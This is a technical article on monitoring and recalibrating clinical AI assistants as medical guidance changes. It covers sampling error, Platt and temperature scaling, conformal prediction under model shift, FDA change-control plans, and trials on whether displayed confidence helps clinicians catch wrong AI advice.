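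Comparing two quarters is harder because both figures have sampling error. With 400 answers in each, the margin on the difference is about 5 points, so a fall from 85% to 82% may be due to chance. Results by specialty are less precise because each uses fewer answers. With 40 answers in each of ten specialties, the margin on each result is about 11 points. Four quarters produce 40 of these results, and about two will fall outside their margins by chance.

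If a clinician needs ten minutes to check an answer against current guidance, checking 400 answers takes 67 hours, and adding a second reviewer doubles the total. Halving the margin of error requires 1,600 answers.

Checking takes less work if staff concentrate on the topics most likely to have gone wrong. Suppose 5% of questions concern recently revised guidelines. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 of them, so staff could instead mark 100 of these and 300 others. If the model gets 40% of the first group right and 88% of the second, weighting each group by its share of all questions gives an overall accuracy of 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 88, or 85.6%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 76%.

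### When the marks are wrong

Predictions of patient outcomes can't be checked until the outcomes are known, which takes at least a month for a model of 30-day mortality. Reviewers can mark an answer about a guideline the same day, but a backlog can also delay the check. If they reach April's answers in July, the model may have given outdated advice for three months before anyone counts the errors.

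Reviewers also make mistakes, and the effect depends on which answers they get wrong. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%. If reviewers mark a random 5% of all answers incorrectly, they will measure 77%, and the model will look worse than it is. If they instead see the model's answer first, find it persuasive and accept a quarter of the wrong answers, they will measure 85%. A model with an average confidence of 85% would then look perfectly calibrated while being 5 points overconfident.

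The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, raises this problem in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its guidance for makers who plan to update their products. The FDA asks whether errors in the reference labels are independent of the device's errors or tend to occur with them.

A hospital can reduce the model's influence on reviewers by having them answer the question before they see the model's answer, and by hiding its stated confidence. It can also add answers with known errors to the sample. If reviewers miss 10 of 40, they are probably missing a sizeable share of the real errors too, though with so few planted answers the true share could be from about 14% to 40%.

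### Correcting the confidence scores

Recalibration changes the score that users see without changing the model. The common methods adjust the log-odds of the score $c$, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is the scale that logistic regression uses.

Intercept correction adds the same amount to every log-odds. In the Veterans Affairs kidney data, the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Assume that nothing else changed, so that patients with the injury had the same mix of characteristics as before, and so did patients without it. The log-odds of every prediction should then change by

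$$\ln\frac{0.062}{0.938} - \ln\frac{0.077}{0.923} \approx -0.23$$

A predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. The correction lowers this to −1.62, a risk of about 16.5%. The same correction lowers a predicted risk of 5% to 4%. In practice the mix of patients changes too, so developers choose the shift in log-odds that makes the average prediction match the observed rate in recent patients.

Intercept correction fails when high scores are further off than low ones. Platt scaling handles this by also multiplying the log-odds:

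$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The developer fits $a$ and $b$ by logistic regression on marked answers. A $b$ below 1 makes the scores less spread out. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets $a = 0$ and $b = 1/T$. A temperature $T$ above 1 therefore pulls every score towards 50%.

The table shows how each method, fitted to the same 100 answers, affects the two-level model from the first worked example. That model's 90% answers were right 75% of the time, and its 60% answers needed no correction.

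| Method | Fitted values | 90% becomes | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | $a = -0.54$ | 84% | 47% |
| Temperature scaling | $T = 1.94$ | 76% | 55% |
| Platt scaling | $a = 0.25$, $b = 0.39$ | 75% | 60% |

Intercept correction matches the average exactly but gets both levels wrong. Platt scaling fits perfectly in this example partly because it has two adjustable numbers, which can always match two levels. With real scores, the fit is approximate.

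For multiple-choice questions, developers usually apply temperature scaling to all the options together. They divide the model's raw score for each option by a temperature $T$, then convert the scores to probabilities. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, a temperature of 2 lowers the 97% to 77%.

A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the developer has to cap it before fitting, for instance at 99%. The fit also needs enough errors. At 85% accuracy, 400 answers contain about 60 errors, fewer than the 100 to 200 that Van Calster and colleagues suggest for testing a model. Combining two quarters' answers gives about 120 errors. The developer should then test the corrected scores on the following quarter's answers, which played no part in the fit.

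As long as $b$ is positive, these methods all keep the answers in the same order of confidence, so outdated answers stay among the confident ones, as they did after the uniform cut.

### Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

Recalibration is enough when the gap between confidence and accuracy is similar across topics and AUROC has not fallen. If the errors cluster in topics with revised guidelines, the model needs the new guidance, either in its library or through training. If accuracy on a topic is too low for clinical use, or the model confidently gives dangerous doses, the hospital should stop it from answering on that topic until it passes on a fresh sample. The hospital may be able to keep using the model for other topics.

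A study of outcome models gives some evidence of how much retraining can add. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) used records of 141,696 patients at a Kansas hospital to predict acute kidney injury. It compared a model trained on data from 2010 and 2011 with models refitted to each year from 2012 to 2017. Refitting raised AUROC by up to 0.051, and the gain tended to grow as the old model aged. Recalibration could not have produced this gain, because it does not change how the model ranks patients, which is what AUROC measures.

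Combining the old model, adapted to the new data, with a newly fitted one worked better throughout than refitting on new data alone. The study reports only AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the combined model's percentages were accurate.

The timing of updates also matters. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, note that about 13 years passed between the original EuroSCORE and its revision, while the developers of QRISK, a British heart-risk score, update it every year. They propose monitoring every model continuously and either updating it when monitoring shows a need or letting it update itself with each new patient. A self-updating model responds to change faster, but a patient whose condition hasn't changed could get a different risk estimate from one day to the next, and methods for validating such models are lacking.

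For a model that answers clinical questions, continuous monitoring with occasional updates seems better than continuous updating, because reviewers need a fixed version to check. Jenkins and colleagues also recommend scoring each new prediction before using it to update the model, so that every prediction is a fair test.

They also warn that a model fitted to five years of data with a steady trend will suit the middle of that period. A correction fitted to a year of marked answers would suit medicine as it was about six months earlier. Pooling quarters to collect enough errors therefore makes the correction less current, and a hospital with few reviewers can't avoid this trade-off.

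### Answer sets and their guarantee

Testoni and Calixto used conformal prediction to produce short lists of possible answers. The method guarantees a hit rate, which is the share of lists that include the correct answer.

Suppose a developer wants a hit rate of 90% and has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The score for each question is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. The developer takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.92, the list for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 8%. In general, with $n$ questions and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score.

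The guarantee assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all 100 were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold.

A revised guideline breaks this assumption. A model trained on the old mammogram advice might give the new starting age a probability of only 3%, so the list would leave it out. The hit rate would fall further below 90% as users asked more questions of this kind. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average across all questions. If revised topics made up 5% of questions, a system could include the correct answer for 93% of questions on unchanged guidance and only 40% on revised guidance, and still average 90%.

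Adaptive versions adjust the tolerated miss rate after every marked answer:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the list missed the correct answer and 0 if it included it, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. With a target of 10% and $\gamma = 0.02$, a hit raises the tolerated rate from 10% to 10.2%, while a miss lowers it from 10% to 8.2%, which makes the next list longer or leaves it unchanged. In the long run, the miss rate approaches 10% no matter how the questions or answers change.

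A hospital may never mark enough answers for the long-run guarantee to be useful. With these settings, the average miss rate after $T$ marked answers is guaranteed only to be within $46/T$ of the target, which is 11.5 percentage points after 400 answers and 2.3 after 2,000. The actual rate will usually be closer, but a hospital that marks 400 answers a quarter gets little from the guarantee. The method could also reach its target by giving longer lists for every topic while still missing most of the revised recommendations.

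Other researchers have tried to make conformal prediction for language models less sensitive to change. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses changes of subject area, and *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) draws on the model's internal representations. A change of subject area is a different problem from a change in the correct answer to an existing question, so a developer would still have to test either method on guideline revisions with known dates.

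### When the model itself changes

Exchangeability can also fail when the questions and the model's weights stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small open models under 12 combinations of temperature and quantization (storing weights with less precision to save memory). They aimed for a 90% hit rate.

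On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult general questions, they ran the models at low precision and a temperature of 0.5. The hit rate averaged 90.2% when they had set the threshold under the same conditions. It averaged 63.9%, with a low of 50.8%, when they had set the threshold under one of the other 11 combinations.

For example, suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% at a temperature of 1. If the threshold for listing an option is 8%, the list has three options. At a temperature of 0.5, the same raw scores give probabilities of about 83%, 14%, 2% and less than 1%, so the list drops the third option, even if it is correct.

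The same kind of mismatch caused severe failures for some models and question sets, mild failures for others, and hit rates above the target for still others. The tests weren't medical, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. One remedy in the paper is to compute a threshold for every setting and use the most cautious one. This protects against all the settings tested but tends to make the lists longer.

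A hospital that uses a hosted model may not know these settings, and the vendor can also replace the whole model. Guan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to maths, coding and sensitive questions changed over time, and GPT-4 became worse at following instructions. A model that follows instructions less reliably may also respond differently when asked for a percentage, even if its medical knowledge is the same.

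The hospital can detect many changes to the vendor's model by sending it the same 200 questions every week. It should first repeat the questions several times on one version to learn how many answers vary by chance. If 4% normally change and one week 15% do, the vendor has probably changed the model. The correction fitted to the old version no longer applies, so the hospital should hide the confidence scores until reviewers have marked new answers. If the vendor offers a fixed version, the hospital should use it and test the replacement before switching.

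### What US rules let a maker change

In the United States, a maker usually needs a new FDA submission before making a significant change to a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency review some changes in advance. Changes covered by the plan don't each need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025), a plan has to describe the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects.

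The December 2024 version says a plan may allow the maker to retrain the model on new data to improve its performance, provided that the data come from the intended patients and use the same type of input. A plan may also allow new sources of input, such as another brand of scanner. Some plans may cover use in a specific patient group within the original population, once the maker has enough data on that group. The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the maker can test.

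By that description, a plan could cover regular recalibration if it specified the method, the data and the required result. The maker can name drift as a trigger for retraining. Updates can be automatic or differ between hospitals if the plan provides for it. The FDA also wants to know how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that performance reflects current patients and standards of care.

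The maker must keep the test data separate from training and compare the updated device with both the original and the last version. If a change fails the preset criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker should record the failure and drop the change. A maker that departs from the plan's methods will probably need a new submission, even for a change on the list.

These plans apply only to devices, and some software for clinicians falls outside that definition. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) lists the four legal conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as guidelines, support a professional's decisions, and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. An assistant for patients would fail the third condition, but a guideline assistant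 for doctors might meet all four. No FDA-reviewed plan would then govern updates to the doctors' assistant.

A plan can't easily cover a vendor replacing the underlying model, because the maker can't describe in advance a change that it learns about afterwards. In August 2026, the FDA raised the issue in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is explicitly not draft or final guidance. The agency asked how its expectations should apply to makers that don't control the underlying model, and suggested that monitoring may have to cover that model too, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Comments were due by October 19. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance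 on AI, surgical robots next year*). In the meantime, makers can ask for a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes and keep the old version available long enough for clinicians to mark a sample of answers from the new one.

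## Whether showing confidence helps clinicians catch errors

However well a hospital recalibrates a model, its confidence scores protect patients only if clinicians act on them. A doctor who sees "50, every two years (57% confident)" might look up the current guideline, or might read the answer and ignore the score. Several research groups have tested how clinicians respond to similar signals, but most of those signals did not come from the model that gave the advice.

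### Two ways to use advice well

A doctor can gain from an assistant's good advice and lose from its bad advice in the same hour, and an average accuracy figure mixes the two. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated them by having each doctor answer a question alone, look at the assistant's answer, and then answer again. This gives two measures:

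- The adoption rate covers decisions in which the doctor was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the right answer.
- The resistance rate covers decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the right answer.

In the paper, the adoption rate is called relative AI reliance and the resistance rate is called relative self-reliance. Ideally both would be 100%. A doctor who accepts all of the assistant's answers has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and a doctor who ignores the assistant has the reverse.

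The 46 participants, dermatology physicians from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions with help from CORA, an assistant built on the open model Llama-4 Scout. CORA cited its sources but showed no confidence score. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). With so few cases of wrong advice, the true resistance rate could be from about 51% to 78%.

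Doctors may have improved partly because they thought about the question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. But in the 44 cases where doctor and assistant were both wrong, no doctor ended up with the right answer. Reconsidering alone therefore probably contributed little, unless those questions were the hardest.

The two rates determine how much an assistant changes accuracy:

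$$A_1 = A_0 + a\,g - (1-r)\,h$$

Here $A_0$ is the doctor's accuracy alone and $A_1$ the accuracy with help, $a$ is the adoption rate and $r$ the resistance rate. The share of decisions in which only the advice was right is $g$, and the share in which only the doctor was right is $h$. In this study $g$ was 23.2% and $h$ was 6.5%, so right advice added 14.9 points and wrong advice took away 2.3. (Another 0.8 points went when doctors dropped right answers that CORA had agreed with, probably by mistake.)

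The same habits would do harm on topics where the model is out of date. Suppose doctors know the new recommendation 60% of the time and the model gives it 20% of the time, independently of each other. The advice alone would be right in 8% of decisions, and the doctor alone in 48%. At the rates from this study, right advice would add about 5 points to the doctors' accuracy and wrong advice would remove 17, lowering it from 60% to 48%. Doctors would follow wrong advice at the same rate as before, but the assistant would be wrong more often when they were right.

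A useful confidence score should help doctors accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, because the right answers would tend to have higher scores. If the score is low for every answer, it can only help doctors reject more wrong answers by making them reject more right ones too.

### How far wrong advice pulls doctors

The clearest evidence on language models comes from a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them, while the other got a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into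 three of the six.

The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may be even larger. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't know from it whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

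The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a bigger effect among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

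An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a real product, and the radiologists weren't treating real patients. But the order of events is realistic, because a model that goes out of date also gives a long run of good answers first. Its users therefore have good reason to trust it when the errors begin.

### A traffic light for 72 doctors

Showing doctors a warning can reduce this damage, at least in an experiment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports a trial with much the same design. In it, 72 doctors evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the recommendations in three cases contained planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and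 a percentage with a coloured light for each recommendation.

The percentage did not come from ChatGPT's own answer. According to the trial's registry entry, as ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces it, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The colour depended on how the average compared with ChatGPT's usual accuracy:

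- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models gave 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 90%. Ratings of 97%, 95% and 90% average 94%, so the light is orange. If the third rating drops to 40%, the average falls to about 77% and the light turns red. A single low rating can therefore trigger a warning, and any rating below 100% rules out green.

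Qazi and colleagues found that the treatment group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Under the scoring rules in a later copy of the registry entry (Syfrah, 2026), the most accurate leading diagnosis gets 18 points, a reasonable one gets 9, and each other item gets at most 1. If the other items in a case total 12 points, which is a natural reading of the rules, the leading diagnosis makes up 60% of the score. Getting one more of the six leading diagnoses completely right would then raise a doctor's average by 10 points, so the whole effect would equal about three extra correct diagnoses for every four doctors. That is a worthwhile gain, but the interval also allows for a very small one.

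The trial can't show which addition helped, because the doctors in the treatment group saw the accuracy reminder and the light together. Either might have made them more careful. A trial with four groups (neither, reminder only, light only, both) would separate the effects.

It is also unclear which colour the light showed for each wrong recommendation. Qazi and colleagues dated the protocol December 26, 2025, three weeks before the first doctor enrolled, so the plan predates the results. The registry entry gives the colour rules and a plan to compare the effect between colours, but doesn't list the colour of each case. If all three wrong recommendations got red and all three right ones got orange, the light separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and the doctors had a far better signal than any confidence score has given on medical questions. If some wrong recommendations got orange,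 the reminder or a general feeling of caution must have contributed more to the effect.

The light probably looked better in the study than it would in practice, because the researchers had altered the recommendations and GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. It might have rated its own mistakes much higher, since whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also make that diagnosis look right on a second reading. Checking with other models helps only where they make different mistakes. Three models that all learned the 2016 mammogram advice could all approve its outdated recommendation to screen every two years from age 50.

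The error rate also affects how useful a confidence display is. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, while CORA's advice was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, or 12.5%. If a light turned red for 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, 75% of red lights would mark real errors at the trial's error rate, but only 30% would at CORA's. Doctors who check seven right answers for every three wrong ones may stop checking, as staff do with sepsis alerts.

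Finally, the trial enrolled 72 doctors, although its registry entry listed a target of 50. If the researchers decided to continue enrolling after seeing early results, the reported P value of 0.016 would overstate the strength of the evidence.

### The record on similar cases

Some indirect evidence suggests that the accuracy reminder did little by itself. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how it had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

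Unlike an overall figure of 90%, a record such as "31 of 40 right on recent questions about lung-cancer drugs" gives a reader a reason to treat one answer differently from another. The participants also made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better, which Wang takes as a sign that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation. Wang applies the results to physicians but doesn't describe the 272 participants as physicians, so the results still need to be tested with physicians.

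A hospital that grades a sample of the assistant's answers every quarter already has most of what it needs to display how many recent answers on a topic were right, provided that it regrades old answers when a guideline changes. Otherwise, the display could have shown a doctor in May 2024 that 38 of the last 40 answers about mammograms were right, when the advice in nearly all of them had just become outdated. A recently revised topic also has few new answers to count, so the display might need to show only that the guidance has changed.

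### Pharmacists who saw a model's own uncertainty

In a randomized study, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in each bottle with a reference picture and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI that recommended accepting or rejecting. For half of the pharmacists, the AI also displayed a plot of its uncertainty, which it had computed itself.

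The AI was an image classifier rather than a language model. It analyzed each pill photograph 50 times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and the plot showed the 50 probabilities it gave to its chosen drug. Probabilities bunched near 100% indicated high confidence, while a wide spread indicated uncertainty. This method is similar to sampling several answers from a language model.

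The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The pharmacists saw the advice and the photographs together, so there is no record of what they would have decided before seeing the advice. Adoption and resistance rates can't be calculated without that record, and comparing the groups is the nearest substitute.

| Bottle and advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | AI without plot | AI with plot |
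|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The second row, in which the AI approves a wrong drug, matters most for safety. The 15 pharmacists in each group saw two such bottles each, so the percentages stand for 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence for Lester and colleagues' conclusion that the plot acted as a safeguard in these cases.

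The evidence that the confidence plot helped is stronger, but still modest, for cases where the AI wrongly rejected a good bottle. Pharmacists who saw the plot overruled the AI about 207 times in 240, compared with 195 times for those who didn't see it. Both groups did worse than pharmacists working without the AI.

When the AI correctly recommended accepting a bottle, pharmacists who saw the plot rejected it 5.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for those who saw only the recommendation. Over all 100 bottles, pharmacists with the plot missed about one wrong drug and rejected about six good bottles, compared with about two missed and three to four rejected without it. The plot therefore prevented about one missed error but added two or three unnecessary checks, which most pharmacists would probably accept.

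The trade-off from showing the plot would be worse in an ordinary pharmacy, where errors are rarer. Nearly a quarter of the bottles in the experiment held the wrong drug, whereas the paper gives a rate of 1.5% for dispensing errors in practice. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the experiment, those with the plot would reject 59 of every 1,000 correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved, compared with 8 for those without it.

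Pharmacists decided faster with the plot than with the AI's recommendation alone or with no AI, except when the AI wrongly rejected a bottle. The recommendation alone saved no time compared with working without AI. Faster decisions are welcome when the AI is right, but pharmacists with the plot were also faster when the AI approved the wrong drug, when they should have slowed down.

The plots showed the model's real uncertainty, but for an artificial mix of bottles. The researchers lowered the model's accuracy from its normal 98.5% to 79% by selecting many photographs that it had misidentified, which gave them enough errors to study. This also made the plots less reliable, since a prediction that looked certain was more likely to be wrong in the experiment than in normal use. The plots might help more at their usual reliability.

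*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the same experiment, with the pharmacists' trust in the AI as the outcome. After each bottle, the pharmacists learned whether their decision was correct and marked their trust on a line from "not at all" to "completely". The group shown the plot had higher trust at the end. The reported P value of 0.04 matches a one-sided test, for an increase only. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.07, so the finding is tentative.

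Pharmacists who saw the plot gained more trust after the AI correctly approved a bottle, and lost more after it approved a wrong drug, than those who didn't see it, as should happen with a good signal. But when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose in the group without the plot and fell in the group with it, perhaps because the plot sometimes looked doubtful even when the advice was right. The pharmacists also learned within seconds whether the AI was right, while a doctor may wait weeks to discover that an answer was wrong, or never find out.

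### When the AI gets worse during use

In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggestions became less reliable after the first ten. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger decline. The researchers asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. The AI's recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The AI did not show how confident it was in its recommendations.

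The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by always following the AI. From the second block on, they did worse with the AI's advice than a comparison group did before seeing it. They evidently rejected some of the wrong recommendations, because their accuracy in those blocks stayed above the AI's, but they followed enough of them to do worse than with no AI.

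Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

A short calculation shows why so few participants noticed the AI's decline. They had only their own judgement to compare with the AI's, so the only sign they could see was more frequent disagreement. If a doctor is right 75% of the time and makes errors unrelated to the AI's, the two disagree on 30% of recordings when the AI is right 90% of the time, 45% when it is right 60% of the time, and 50% when it is right half the time. In a block of ten recordings, disagreements would therefore rise from about three to four or five, a change that chance alone can easily produce. A doctor who blames some of the disagreements on his own hearing is even less likely to notice the decline.

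The participants seem to have blamed themselves. In the group that classified each sound before seeing the AI's advice, the accuracy of those first answers stayed steady, but participants' confidence in them fell from block to block, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt their own judgement rather than the AI's.

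In the final block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation ended with lower accuracy (52%) than those who saw the recommendation first (65%), even though answering first was meant to protect them from following bad advice. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and its picture in that block, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so it is unclear whether participants were reacting to the bad advice or to the confusing display.

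Medical knowledge usually changes more slowly than this, which makes the change harder to notice. If an AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the doctor in the calculation above disagrees with it on 32.5% of answers instead of 30%, or one more answer in every 40. When a guideline is revised, disagreement may not rise at all, because a doctor who hasn't read the 2024 mammogram statement will agree with a model that wasn't trained on it. Even attentive clinicians therefore can't replace the quarterly check of marked answers.

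Schlicker and colleagues recommend that AI systems display uncertainty to make monitoring easier. This could help when a microphone is faulty, since a garbled recording may well make the model less confident. It wouldn't help after a guideline is revised if the model repeats the old advice just as confidently as before. Nobody has run the experiment with a confidence score on the screen. The most relevant version would compare a score that falls as the AI gets worse with one that stays high.

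### A chest-pain trial that has yet to report

*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a planned, registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco, will test another way of showing uncertainty. In it, 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants will review eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness, estimate the probability of five possible diagnoses, see an AI's output, and estimate again. The output will give either an ordinary probability or one that builds on the clinician's own estimate, each with or without a 95% confidence interval. Every clinician will see all four formats.

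The version that builds on the clinician's estimate uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the AI's evidence favours a diagnosis:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A doctor who gives a pulmonary embolism a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 6 raises those odds to 1.5, or a 60% chance. A colleague who started at 5% would end at about 24% on the same evidence. With an ordinary AI probability, both doctors would see the same number and have to combine it with their own judgement.

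The interval in "60%, with an interval from 45% to 75%" describes how precisely the AI can estimate a patient's risk, whereas a language model's stated confidence is its estimate of the chance that an answer is correct. Clinicians may still respond to a wide interval much as they would to a low confidence score, by relying more on their own judgement.

Half of the AI outputs in the trial will be deliberately misleading, and the researchers plan to examine whether either format helps clinicians recover from the misleading ones. The results could show whether clinicians rely less on a prediction with a wide interval. Because all the outputs are simulated, the results can't show whether a real model gives wider intervals when its predictions are wrong. UCSF lists the trial as not yet accepting participants, and it has no results.

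### Real scores and idealized ones

Of these studies, only the pharmacists' experiment showed clinicians both uncertainty computed by the advising model and errors that model had really made. Its results suggest that a real score helps pharmacists decide faster and catch somewhat more wrong drugs, but also leads them to reject more good bottles. The experiment does not settle whether the score helps them catch an error that the AI has confidently approved.

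The 7.6-point gain came from a test in which three strong models judged errors that researchers had planted, a more favourable setup than one model rating its own answers. It shows that doctors will use a good warning. With one model's own confidence, the size of the gain would depend on how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On the ultrasound cases, for example, GPT-5's single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72, so many wrong answers still had high scores.

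No published trial appears to have shown clinicians a language model's own stated confidence, trained or untrained, and measured how often they adopted right advice and resisted wrong advice. One obstacle is the number of decisions required. To detect a rise in the resistance rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

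decisions in which the doctor was right and the model wrong. For a rise from 65% to 80%, that is 135. In the dermatology study, only 48 of 736 decisions were of this kind. At that rate, each group would need about 2,070 decisions, or 130 doctors answering 16 questions each. The true number would be higher, because answers from the same doctor tend to be alike.

Planting errors is an easy way around this problem, but planted errors lack the model's real confidence scores. A better way is to collect questions the model actually got wrong, use them for half of the test, and show each one with the confidence the model stated. If doctors' initial answers were right on about half of these questions, as they were when CORA was wrong, about 33 doctors per group would be enough.

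Choosing questions this way distorts calibration. Of 100 answers at 90% confidence, a calibrated model gets 90 right. If the researchers keep the ten wrong answers and only ten of the right ones, half of the remaining answers marked 90% are wrong. Doctors who learn the result after every question would soon distrust the number. The researchers should give no feedback during the session, and weight the results afterwards to match how often the model errs in practice.

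The test should include questions whose answers changed in guideline revisions that the model missed, and these should be analysed separately. One group of doctors would see only the outdated answer, "50, every two years", and the other would also see the model's stated confidence. A stated confidence of 95% might make doctors less likely to check the answer.

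## Hedged wording, explanations and withheld answers

An assistant can tell a reader that an answer may be wrong by giving a percentage, but it can also write "probably", shade the doubtful words, explain its reasoning, cite a source or decline to answer. Patients and clinicians respond differently to some of these signals, so a result from one group may not hold for the other.

### "Probably" and "very likely"

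Hedged wording takes no extra effort and reads naturally, but lay readers may hardly notice it. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to read 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Eight replies had a confident tone and seven a tentative one. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate whether the chatbot sounded confident and whether they would follow its advice. The table below averages the published scores by tone and accuracy.

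| Replies | Number | "Sounds confident" | "I would follow it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident tone | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative tone | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident tone | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, tentative tone | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

A reply's tone changed its confidence rating by about 0.1, while its accuracy changed the rating by more than 1. People apparently rated a reply as confident when they agreed with it.

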